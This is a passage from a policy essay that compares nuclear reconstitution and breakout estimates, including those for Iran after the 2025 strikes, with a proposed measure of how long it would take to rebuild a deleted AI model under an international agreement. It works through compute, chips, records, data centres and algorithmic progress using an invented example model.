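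George Perkovich and James Acton had dealt with much of this a year earlier in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008). They devoted a chapter to hedging and to what should become of weapons expertise on the way to zero and afterwards. Their answer to the kind of crisis Schelling described is largely that governments would not get to zero while the disputes most likely to cause a great war, such as those over Taiwan and Kashmir, were still dangerous, so such crises should be much rarer by the time the last bomb was gone.

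Settling old disputes before disarming is a good answer to the concern that today's rivalries would carry over unchanged into a disarmed world. It is less reassuring about a dispute that breaks out thirty years later, and it does not answer Schelling's question of what other countries would do if a political party somewhere campaigned to leave the treaty.

The two sides also disagree about how safe the present is. Schelling favoured deep cuts but not abolition, and noted that the world had gone more than 63 years without nuclear use, through some eight wars in which one side had the weapons. To him, it seemed unwise to give that up for a nervous world in which countries had plans to rebuild their arsenals. His argument assumes that non-use will continue, and a single unbroken run, whether due to luck or prudence, is weak evidence that it will.

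### Arsenals in pieces

Some writers think the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would keep a disarmed world stable. In *The Abolition* (1984), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a government would know it had little to gain from cheating, because its rivals could rebuild too. Abolition would also lengthen the time between a decision to fight a nuclear war and the first explosion from minutes to weeks.

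Michael Mazarr gave the idea a more practical form in *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1995). Governments would ban assembled weapons but store the parts separately. Nobody could launch by mistake or on impulse, but an attacker would still have to expect nuclear retaliation once the victim had reassembled its weapons. States under this plan would keep far more than South Africa did, so they could rebuild much faster.

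Schelling disliked proposals to store warheads far from their missiles, and his reasons apply here too. An enemy could disable such a weapon by hitting the missile, the warhead or the transport that brings them together. International inspections would also reveal where the warheads are stored. A government that starts assembling weapons in a crisis alarms the other side, which may then strike before the work is done. These problems would be worse for a small arsenal at a handful of sites than for a large one scattered over a continent.

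A government that relies on rebuilding as a deterrent wants to rebuild quickly at sites an enemy cannot find, while one that wants a rival's capability gone wants any rebuilding by that rival to be slow and at sites inspectors know. A treaty can aim at one or the other, and negotiators need to choose which before they discuss how many months rebuilding should take.

### Iran after the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined about a week later with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Officials then gave sharply different estimates of how far the attacks had set Iran back. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collected most of the early ones. The last row of the table comes from a May 2026 Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources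 say*.

| Who | Estimate | What the time refers to |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | "maybe a few months" | setback to the programme |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, June 2025 | "a matter of months" | getting some enrichment running again |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | one to two years | setback to the programme |
| CIA director and director of national intelligence, June 2025 | "years" | rebuilding the wrecked facilities |
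| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | "many years" | setback to Iran's ability to build weapons |
| US intelligence agencies, as of May 2026 | nine months to a year, up from three to six months | producing the material and building one bomb |

Some of these estimates are compatible, since Iran could have a few centrifuges spinning within months and still need years to restore the plants at Natanz and Fordow. In a CBS interview reported by the Californian station KION, Grossi objected to making such estimates, saying that "this hourglass approach in weapons of mass destruction is not a good idea", but he also gave his own figure of a few months.

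Other estimates conflict because the agencies disagreed about what Iran still had, and the uranium matters most. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. If Iran had a hidden hall of 500 IR-2m centrifuges, each doing about four units of enrichment work a year, an ideal plant of that size would produce a bomb's worth from this stock in about three weeks. Starting from natural uranium, it would take more than two years. An official who counts the uranium as lost will therefore give a much longer estimate than one who counts it as buried but recoverable.

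Most outside analysts think Iran's uranium is recoverable. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports an estimate by David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kilograms are under Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest probably at Natanz. The uranium is stored as a gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. US intelligence reportedly believes Iranians can still reach the Isfahan store through a narrow opening. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, reportedly told senators that American bombs could not destroy the deepest tunnels there. By the spring of 2026, US officials were considering a ground raid to retrieve the uranium.

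The state of the centrifuges is less clear. The White House, in *Experts Agree* (2025), quoted Grossi as saying that vibration from the bombs had wrecked the delicate machines. The Defense Intelligence Agency's early report called them largely intact, according to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Department intelligence report suggests...*. Both could be partly right. Iran had been making centrifuges for four years without IAEA monitoring, so it may have a store of them that the bombs never touched, and nobody outside the country knows its size. Vice-President JD Vance said that leaving Iran with 60 per cent uranium but no way to enrich it further would be "mission success", which holds only if there is no such store.

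The CIA based its estimate of "years" on a different step, turning uranium gas into metal for a bomb's core. CIA's *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) mentioned only key facilities, but Ratcliffe told lawmakers in private that the strikes had destroyed Iran's only plant for this step, according to Associated Press' *CIA chief told lawmakers Iran nuclear program set back years* (2025). The later intelligence estimate of nine months to a year makes this argument hard to accept. That estimate covers building the bomb as well as enrichment, so it would have to be longer if the metal plant took years to replace.

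On those figures, the strikes added about six months, so the leaked early assessment was more accurate than the public claims of years. A further campaign that began on 28 February 2026 had not changed the estimate by May. American attacks in that war concentrated on conventional forces, and Iran's remaining nuclear material was probably too deep underground to hit.

The estimate may be too short, because Israel killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists in June 2025. Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and that the killings made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Grossi put more weight on what remained, saying that nobody can undo Iran's knowledge. Former Israeli officials similarly said in a 2026 Ynet article that destroying any single component would not make the program disappear, pointing to the uranium,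 the advanced centrifuges and the expertise together.

Ratcliffe also argued that Iran's air defences were so badly damaged that Israel could easily bomb any new plant. The estimate of nine months to a year is how long Iran would need if nobody interfered. A government that expects to be bombed halfway through rebuilding may take far longer, or may go underground and work more slowly out of sight.

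Outsiders lost most of their view of the programme after the strikes. Iran passed a law restricting cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power station. The agency's rules call for monthly checks on material like the 60 per cent uranium, but by November 2026 it had made none for 17 months. It does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started. Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot resume while it is under threat of attack. In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

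Under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, and inspectors would probably have seen it start. Iran may now need about a year to build a finished bomb, but other governments could miss the first several months of that work. In October 2026 Vance told Reuters that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity to end the war. Murphy (2026), in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, found it unclear what Vance meant, and inspectors currently can't say how much capacity Iran still has.

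## Defining reconstitution time for an AI model

Unless people first agreed on what they were timing, their estimates of how long it would take to reconstitute a deleted AI model would vary as widely as the estimates for Iran's nuclear program did after the strikes.

Reconstitution time is the shortest time in which a particular actor could regain a particular capability, given what it kept, the resources it can use and how secretly it works. The clock starts when the actor decides to rebuild, which may be years after the deletion, and stops when it has a model that passes an agreed test. Anyone who gives a figure therefore has to specify the actor, these conditions and the test.

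These choices can change the estimate by years. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, modelled a country's secret project to build a first batch of six simple uranium bombs. On a budget of $190 million, the project took 338 weeks (six and a half years). With twice the money, staff and materials, it took 260 weeks. With the original resources and a stolen stock of highly enriched uranium, it took 208 weeks, two and a half years less than the first estimate for the same end point. The model also assumes a well-run project, so if the real one is badly run and takes longer, the estimate errs on the side of caution. That is a good reason to define reconstitution time as the shortest time rather than the most likely one.

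Reconstitution time depends on who is rebuilding the model. A government could take chips and staff from several companies at once, so its reconstitution time is probably shorter than that of any one laboratory in the country.

Secrecy mostly affects how many chips the actor can use. An actor that openly leaves an agreement can use every chip it owns, including those it built while the agreement was in force. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the writers of the AI 2040 scenario, calls these chips "dry tinder" because they would speed up a renewed race. A secret project can use only the chips it can hide, which the post puts at about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power for a competent Chinese effort. The post gives about a 50 per cent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and a 20 per cent chance that a secret project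 overtakes it. On these figures, an estimate that covers only secret rebuilding would leave out the more likely case, in which the deal collapses and actors rebuild openly.

### The critical path

Project planners draw a job as a network of tasks, some of which cannot start until others finish. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines the shortest time in which the job can be done. Tasks off that path have slack, the amount of time they can run late without delaying the job. Harney and colleagues list about 200 tasks for the bomb project. One purchase has 24 weeks of slack, so an embargo that delayed it by 20 weeks would not delay the project.

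The path for an AI model is much simpler. The developer assembles chips, data and staff, and can do all three at once. It then runs experiments to settle the design, trains the model, post-trains it and tests it:

T = max(chips, data, staff) + experiments + training + post-training + testing

When a developer can replace several things at once, only the slowest replacement counts towards reconstitution time. Finke puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months. Suppose a treaty makes a developer dismantle a data centre that would take 12 months to replace and destroy training data that would take four months to collect and clean again. Destroying the data adds no time, because the developer can replace it during construction. Negotiators who want to lengthen reconstitution time have to restrict something on the critical path, the sequence of steps that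 takes longest, and that path can change once they impose the restriction.

The formula overestimates reconstitution time if the later steps overlap. For example, a developer can run small experiments before all its chips arrive and start testing during post-training.

Training time is the compute the run requires divided by the compute available per day:

training days = C ÷ (N × s × 86,400)

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, s the useful speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and 86,400 the number of seconds in a day.

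Model M is an invented example with round numbers. Its developer has deleted every copy of the weights but kept its chips, data, staff and records.

| Model M (invented) | |
|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chips | 100,000 |
| Useful speed of each chip | 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
| Compute available per day | 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Final training run | 96 days |
| Post-training and testing (assumed) | 60 days |
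| Reconstitution time | 156 days, or about five months |

The run takes about 125 times as much compute as Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The 96 days look realistic. A researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, commented on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* that large runs often take up to 90 days, and that run lengths had grown by about 30 per cent a year over a decade. The assumed chip speed may be a little low. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would need about a week for 10²² FLOP, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per chip per second. At that speed, Model M would take about eight weeks to train. But 100,000 chips probably lose more time to breakdowns and to waiting for each other than 16 do, so the slower figure is reasonable. The 60 days are harder to check, though Epoch AI notes that weeks or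 months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement.

The example leaves out experiments because the developer still has its records. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count smaller test runs, synthetic data generation and whole models that the company never releases among the work that comes before the final run. If Model M's developer lost its records and had to repeat experiments that used only as much compute as the final run, it would need another 96 days, for a total of about eight months.

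Extra chips shorten the training run but do little to speed up the other steps. With a million chips, Model M would train in under ten days, but the developer would still need about 70 days in total if post-training and testing took as long as before. Doubling every resource in the bomb project likewise cut the time by less than a quarter, because each task has a minimum length that money cannot reduce. Reconstitution can take very long when chips are scarce. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need about 965 days for the training run alone.

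### Three end points

"Regaining the capability" can mean making the same model again, making a different model that is as good, or getting back to the frontier.

To recreate a model, the developer repeats the recorded recipe on the same data. The new model should behave much like the old one, but its weights would almost certainly not match exactly, because tiny differences in the order of calculations add up over a long training run. Recreating Model M takes 156 days.

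The developer can use any method to make an equally capable model. This can never take longer than remaking the same model, because the old recipe is still available, and it will usually take less time. If methods published since the deletion halved the compute required, a model as capable as Model M would train in 48 days and be ready in 108.

The frontier may have moved since the deletion. Suppose the best models two years later take four times as much compute to train as Model M did. Training one on the same 100,000 chips would take 386 days, or 446 with post-training and testing, and by then the frontier would probably have moved again. But if every developer had deleted its best models under a worldwide agreement, the frontier might be well below Model M. The developer could already be at the frontier, in which case its reconstitution time to the frontier would be zero.

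So one deletion gives a reconstitution time of 108, 156 or 446 days, depending on the end point, even with the same chips and staff. The right end point depends on the reason for deleting the model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after other companies have made something better, so the end point should be equal capability. A government worried about a military rival may care more about the time to reach the frontier. The time to make the same model is the easiest to calculate, but it will usually overstate how long the danger is gone.

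A definition based on equal capability must also specify which capabilities count. Model M might be good at both drafting contracts and breaking into computer networks. A developer that wanted only the hacking ability could train a narrower model, perhaps with much less compute. If an agreement's tests covered everything Model M could do, the measured reconstitution time would be long even though the developer had regained the dangerous ability early.

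### Similar measures with different clocks

Writers on AI agreements use several other measures of time that are easy to confuse with this one.

| Measure | Whose clock | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstitution time | The actor that gave up a capability | Decision to rebuild | It has the capability again |
| Breakout time | Any party to an agreement | Decision to break the limit | It reaches the forbidden capability |
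| Catch-up time | A trailing rival | The leader stops | The rival reaches the leader's level |
| Raw lead | A trailing rival | The date the leader was at the rival's present level | Today |
| Response window | The other governments | The rebuilding begins | The last moment when acting would still stop it |

In AI proposals, breakout time is usually the time needed to reach a capability nobody has built. Scher and colleagues worry that a state that kept its chips could reach superintelligence quickly, and suggest that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They also say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, so C in the training formula is a guess. For a deleted model, C is recorded in the developer's logs. Reconstitution time is therefore easier to estimate than breakout time, at least on the day of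 the deletion. The two are the same if the forbidden capability is exactly the one the actor gave up.

A raw lead is a poor guide to either. Gan models a rival that advances partly by its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Let δ be the share of the gap that the rival closes each month by learning, and u the ratio of learning to own research at the moment the leader stops. With steady research, the two times are:

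raw lead = u ÷ (δ(1 + u)) and catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

With δ at about 13 per cent and u at 3.9, the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months. The rival slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to learn, and at the end it can rely only on its own research. A developer that is rebuilding doesn't slow down this way because it already has the recipe, so it could easily beat a rival that was six months behind on the day of the deletion.

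Gan also calculates that if research speeds up as stocks of chips grow, catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six after two years of a mutual pause, even though neither country has improved its models. Reconstitution time falls for the same reason, so an agreement should always give the date of its estimate.

The response window is shorter than the reconstitution time because other governments need time to notice the rebuilding and decide what to do. How long the window has to be depends on those governments.

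### Hard cases

Model M's reconstitution time is 156 days only if no hidden copy of the weights survives. If one does, the time is close to zero. It is better to report the chance that a copy survives separately from the time to rebuild if none does, because averaging the two cases would be misleading. If inspectors put the chance of a hidden copy at 10 per cent, the average is about 140 days, which is only slightly below 156 even though there is a one in ten chance that the agreement has achieved nothing. The same applies if a thief copied the weights before the deletion, but the thief is a different actor and needs a separate estimate.

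Suppose no copy of Model M survives, but someone publishes an open-weight model that is just as good. Anyone, including the developer, can download it in an afternoon. Reconstitution time to equal capability drops to almost nothing, while the time to make the same model is still 156 days. This follows from the definition and seems right, since the capability is available again. It also means that a third party can make the equal-capability figure drop overnight, even if the developer has kept every promise.

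The most awkward case is a developer that keeps Model M but removes one ability, for example by training it to forget or refuse anything to do with designing viruses. The developer can then restore the ability with some post-training instead of repeating the final training run, and the amount needed depends on how the ability was removed. If the model merely learned to refuse, the knowledge is probably still in the weights, and a little training may be enough to restore the ability. If the ability is gone, the developer would have to teach it again.

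The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more compute than the draft would allow for new ones, many of them probably open-weight. They thought it feasible to prevent large changes to these models, but not to stop people using them. Model M's 100,000 chips could perform 10²³ FLOP in less than half an hour. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could finish one in a week, and the draft would not monitor a group of chips that small. If restoring an ability takes less than 10²² FLOP, anyone with the weights and those chips has a reconstitution time of about a week, and the attempt would look like ordinary permitted work.

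Removing an ability from a model has an advantage over deleting the model because outsiders can measure the reconstitution time directly. Inspectors can have a skilled team try to restore the ability and record how long it takes. With a deleted model, they would have to rebuild it to find out. An agreement that accepts removal in place of deletion should require this trial, and require it to be repeated as methods improve.

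### A capability line, a compute cap or proof of zero

Negotiators could set a capability line instead, and ban any model that can do certain dangerous things. This is the closest match to what people fear, and Scher and colleagues would prefer it. They settled for a limit on compute because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. A capability line also treats everyone below it alike, even if one developer could cross it next month and another would need three years. Reconstitution time would be different for those two developers, but measuring it requires a capability line as the end point, so it can't replace the line. Negotiators could also choose a length of time first, then permit only models from which a skilled team would need at least that long to reach the dangerous level.

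A compute cap is easier to check than a reconstitution time because inspectors can count chips and hours. But as Finke points out, a cap doesn't stop progress, since better data and algorithms keep improving the models developers can train under it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that limits tied only to training compute need continuous adjustment and will eventually need tests of what models can do as well. Reconstitution estimates need the same updating, but they are better than a cap at showing what would happen if someone broke the rules. Model M's developer could obey a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for ten years, training nothing with more than a five-hundredth of Model M's compute, and still be five months away from rebuilding Model M.

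The most demanding option is proof that nothing is left of the capability, which is even harder to provide than proof that a developer has deleted a file. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state would also have to rule out every hidden site and team. An agreement that required such proof would either never take effect or rely on proof that nobody should believe.

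A figure in months also helps the people who organise inspections to schedule visits, which a cap or a capability line does not. Harack and colleagues note that in nuclear verification, breakout time affects how often inspectors need to visit. Annual visits could miss the whole rebuilding of Model M, while monthly visits would give inspectors about five chances to catch it.

### Inferring the figure

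The main objection is that nobody can observe the reconstitution time of a deleted model. Outsiders have to infer it, and the developer has a strong incentive to make it look long. Even the developer can only estimate it, because the only sure way to measure it is to rebuild the model.

Estimates of reconstitution time for AI models will probably be less certain than estimates of Iran's breakout time were. Iran's breakout time was also an inference, and experts disagreed widely about it, but the work needed to enrich uranium follows from physics and doesn't change from year to year. The compute needed to match Model M will fall as methods improve, and outsiders may not know what the original figure was.

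Inspectors can still establish a minimum reconstitution time. Harack and colleagues point out that compute is finite, so the more of it inspectors can account for, the less is left for anything forbidden. Suppose sales records show that a country has a million chips like those used for Model M, and inspectors know what 950,000 of them are doing. At most 50,000 are free for secret work. Those chips would need 193 days to train Model M, so rebuilding it would take at least 253 days, including post-training and testing. This minimum doesn't depend on the developer's stated intentions, but it does assume that the sales records are complete and that there is no secret chip factory.

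It also gets harder to maintain as training methods improve. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. If a model equal to Model M took a tenth of the compute to train, 5,000 hidden chips could train it in the same 193 days. To keep the minimum at 253 days, inspectors would have to account for 99.5 per cent of the country's chips instead of 95 per cent.

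## Retraining: computing power, time and money

Model M's developer can rebuild the model in 156 days because it already knows how. Developers spend most of their research computing on deciding what to train and how, and only a small part on the final training run.

### What the experiments cost

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research computing went to the final training runs of the models they released. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their computing bills when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu worked out how many chip-hours each company's released models had needed, priced those hours at rental rates and divided the result by the company's bill.

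Some of the money not spent on final runs paid for large rehearsals, which Epoch AI says developers often call "derisking runs". If Model M's final run took a tenth of its developer's research computing, the other work took nine times as long on the same chips, or 868 days. Spending is a good guide to chip time because a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle. A developer that kept its records can skip that other work and rebuild Model M in 156 days. One that lost them and had to repeat everything would need 1,024 days.

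That figure is an upper limit, and the actual figure is probably much lower. A company's research spending includes work on other models and on failed ideas, which nobody would repeat, and the staff would remember much of what they had learned. Losing the records would cause a delay of between a few weeks and the full 868 days, and no published study narrows the range.

The closest evidence comes from companies that follow the leaders. If knowing part of the recipe saves experiments, followers should put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Leaving MiniMax's video models out of the final runs lowers its share to about 12 per cent, though that figure is too low because its research spending still includes work on video. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. It is also a weak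 test of rebuilding, since a follower has to guess at a recipe that a developer with its own records can read.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known case of a cheap final run. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100. At $2 an hour, DeepSeek's run comes to about $5.6 million. That figure excludes experiments, failed attempts, salaries and the cost of building a cluster. If the final run used a similar share of DeepSeek's research computing to those at MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be about $25 million to $45 million. A developer with complete records could hope to rebuild DeepSeek-V3 for close to $5.6 million, but a newcomer could not.

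Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, hardware for 47 to 67 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. A rebuilding team would also spend less on staff, because it would have fewer decisions to make.

### The cost and length of the final run

Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Model M. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 246 million H100-hours, but warns that both figures are based on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

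Those figures imply that each H100 did about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, close to the 6 × 10¹⁴ assumed for Model M. Elsewhere Epoch AI assumes that chips in training reach about 30 per cent of their rated speed, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ for an H100. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would need 193 days for Model M's run, not 96. The 96-day estimate therefore assumes either a very well-run cluster or chips newer than the H100, and an inspector who knew only the number of chips could misjudge the training time by a factor of two.

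Frontier models have probably grown since. The largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, according to a guess in the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, though no developer has confirmed this. Model M's cluster would need about eight months for a run of that size. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data up to July 2026, the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

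Money is unlikely to stop a leading developer from rebuilding a capability. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Repeating a $490 million training run would cost about 5 per cent of that. A company of this size is constrained by how many chips it has and how soon it can use them.

Final runs have been getting longer each year, but Epoch AI expects the growth to stop at around nine months, a length that frontier runs should reach in about 2027. Beyond that point a developer does better to wait, because a run that starts later, with better methods and chips, will finish sooner. If methods improve threefold a year and chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, the longest sensible run is

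1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

This changes the estimate for a developer that has kept only a tenth of its chips. With 10,000 chips, Model M's run takes 965 days if it starts at once. If the developer can't buy better chips but can use better methods as other people publish them, the longest run worth starting is 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or 332 days. After a wait of 354 days, the run will have shrunk to that length and will finish on day 686, nine months earlier than if it had started at once. So 965 days is too long an estimate for any actor that can wait, provided that methods keep improving threefold a year, which an agreement that slowed AI research might prevent.

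### Remaking GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is the best-documented case of other people rebuilding an old model. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has rebuilt it several times and published the code.

| Date | Chips | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI's original) | 32 Google TPU v3s | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| 2024 | 8 H100s | about 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | about $73 |
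| March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.02 hours | about $48 |

The 2026 figures come from the project page of Karpathy (2025), *nanochat*, and from a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. For these figures, a new model counts only if it beats GPT-2's combined score on 22 sets of questions. By March 2026, the cost of training such a model had fallen about 900-fold in seven years. Hobbyists can now train models that score well above GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes training a larger model, mostly in the evenings, that scored 0.384 on the same test, against 0.257 for GPT-2.

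*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, another LessWrong post, breaks down the fall in cost between 2019 and 2024. Computing became about ten times cheaper, because an H100 does nearly five times as many operations per second as Google's 2019 chip and rents for less than half the price. Karpathy's version also needed about a third as many operations, because it went through better text once, whereas OpenAI had probably gone through a smaller collection about ten times. The remaining factor of a little over two came from software that kept the chips busier. According to the post, the prices and the number of passes could be wrong by a factor of four, so the software's contribution might be negligible or quite large.

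From 2024 to March 2026 the cost fell another 14-fold. The type of chip was the same and its rent was only slightly lower, so nearly all of the drop came from better methods and data. In March 2026 the time for a run fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mostly because of a switch to a different collection of text. Over the whole seven years, better and cheaper chips cut the cost of the run about 12-fold, and everything else cut it about 75-fold. This split is rough, partly because Karpathy used a different test in 2024.

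Knowledge of the recipe accounts for part of that 75. The LessWrong post suggests that better text alone gave only a two- to fourfold gain, while better text and better use of it together gave tenfold or more at some scales. The difference came from knowing how much text a model of a given size needs and from not repeating text during training. OpenAI could have had that gain in 2019 if it had known this. Knowing the recipe also removes the need for the experiments that found it, whose cost the $43,000 did not include. A nanochat user sets only the depth of the network, and the program works out the other settings.

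These gains arrive at very different speeds. A developer that deletes a model and rebuilds it within a few months avoids repeating the experiments, but chips and methods will have barely improved, so the final run costs about as much as it did originally. After seven years of an agreement, the run itself might be a small expense. We can't infer how small from GPT-2, because Karpathy's version takes only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a twelve-millionth of Model M's run, and some methods help large models much more than small ones, or the reverse.

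In a related contest, entrants train a small model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, as fast as possible on eight H100s. In October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints from short sequences of words (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). Earlier entrants had needed dozens of small improvements to cut it from 214 seconds to about 40. The contest's founder has warned that some of the winning tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. If an agreement defined regaining a capability by a single score like this one, a developer could quickly meet the definition with a model much worse than the one it had deleted.

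### When the chips are gone

Finke estimates construction at about four months for the fastest build and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. These figures match two Memphis sites that belong to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The four months fit Colossus, which had more than 100,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI finished it in 122 days, when one to two years was typical for a site of that size.

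Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that xAI expected to bring Colossus 2 from the start of construction to one gigawatt in 12 months, while other large American sites took up to 3.6 years. The gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads, which typically add about 30 per cent to the power the computers draw. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses satellite pictures and company filings to date the work. Builders were clearing land by 28 February 2025, and the first cluster, of about 110,000 chips, was running by 19 October, less than eight months later. The computers had 490 megawatts of power in April 2026 and 946 in mid-June. With the overheads, the site therefore passed one gigawatt some 13 to 15 months after work began, which was a little later than planned but still fast.

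xAI had an existing building to start from, and it put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Most builders are slower. Typical build times are 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone and an average wait of four years for electricity in the United States. Between 35 and 50 per cent of planned AI data centres are running late, according to Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026). Epoch AI's dates are approximate too, because permits and sharp satellite pictures appear only now and then.

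A developer that gave up its chips but kept the building and its power supply would avoid most of this wait. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. When it has no better information, it allows 150 days between finishing a roof and switching on the computers, to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. An agreement that removed the chips but left the empty hall would therefore add about six months to the reconstitution time. If the agreement also closed the chip factories, replacing the chips would take far longer, since a new leading-edge plant takes four to five years to build.

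Renting could be much quicker than buying. Cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips within days, which is enough for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's but not Model M's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. If either gave up its chips, the cloud companies would still have them and could lease them back. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together used about six million H100-equivalents (a unit that counts any chip by its speed relative to an H100), out of the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered. An agreement on chips therefore has to bind the cloud companies as well as the developers.

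The number of chips left matters more than the share given up. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it gave up nine-tenths of them, it would still have around 170,000, more than the 100,000 Model M's developer started with, and could train Model M in two to four months. The same cut would delay that developer by years because it would leave only 10,000.

The table applies the formula from the definition to Model M. Every total includes 60 days for post-training and testing, and the last three rows assume that the developer starts training as soon as it can.

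| What the developer lost besides the weights | Days before the final run | Final run (days) | Reconstitution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 96 | 156 days |
| Records, and it repeats a fifth of the experiments | 174 | 96 | 330 days |
| All its chips, and it can buy replacements | 180 | 96 | 336 days |
| Chips and building, at typical construction speed | 365 to 550 | 96 | 17 to 23 months |
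| Nine-tenths of its chips, and it can't replace them | 0 | 965 | 2.8 years |
| Records, and it repeats every experiment | 868 | 96 | 2.8 years |
| Records and nine-tenths of its chips, with no replacements | 8,680 | 965 | 27 years |

If the developer can buy chips freely, keeping the records of its experiments saves the most time. Losing the records adds more time than losing the chips if the developer has to repeat more than about a fifth of its experiments. If an agreement stops the developer from replacing its chips, losing nine-tenths of them adds as much time as losing all the records, because either loss makes the total work take ten times as long. The effects of the two losses multiply, which gives the 27 years in the last row. A developer in that position would wait for better methods or copy someone else's model instead.

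Negotiators can restrict chips far more easily than records. But a chip limit adds years to Model M's reconstitution time only while the developer cannot buy or rent replacements. If it can do either, the limit adds about six months, or somewhat more if the developer also needs a new building.

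## Algorithmic progress shortens the time

Most of the reconstitution times given so far for Model M assume that its final training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is correct on the day of the deletion. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a developer that starts later needs a smaller training run.

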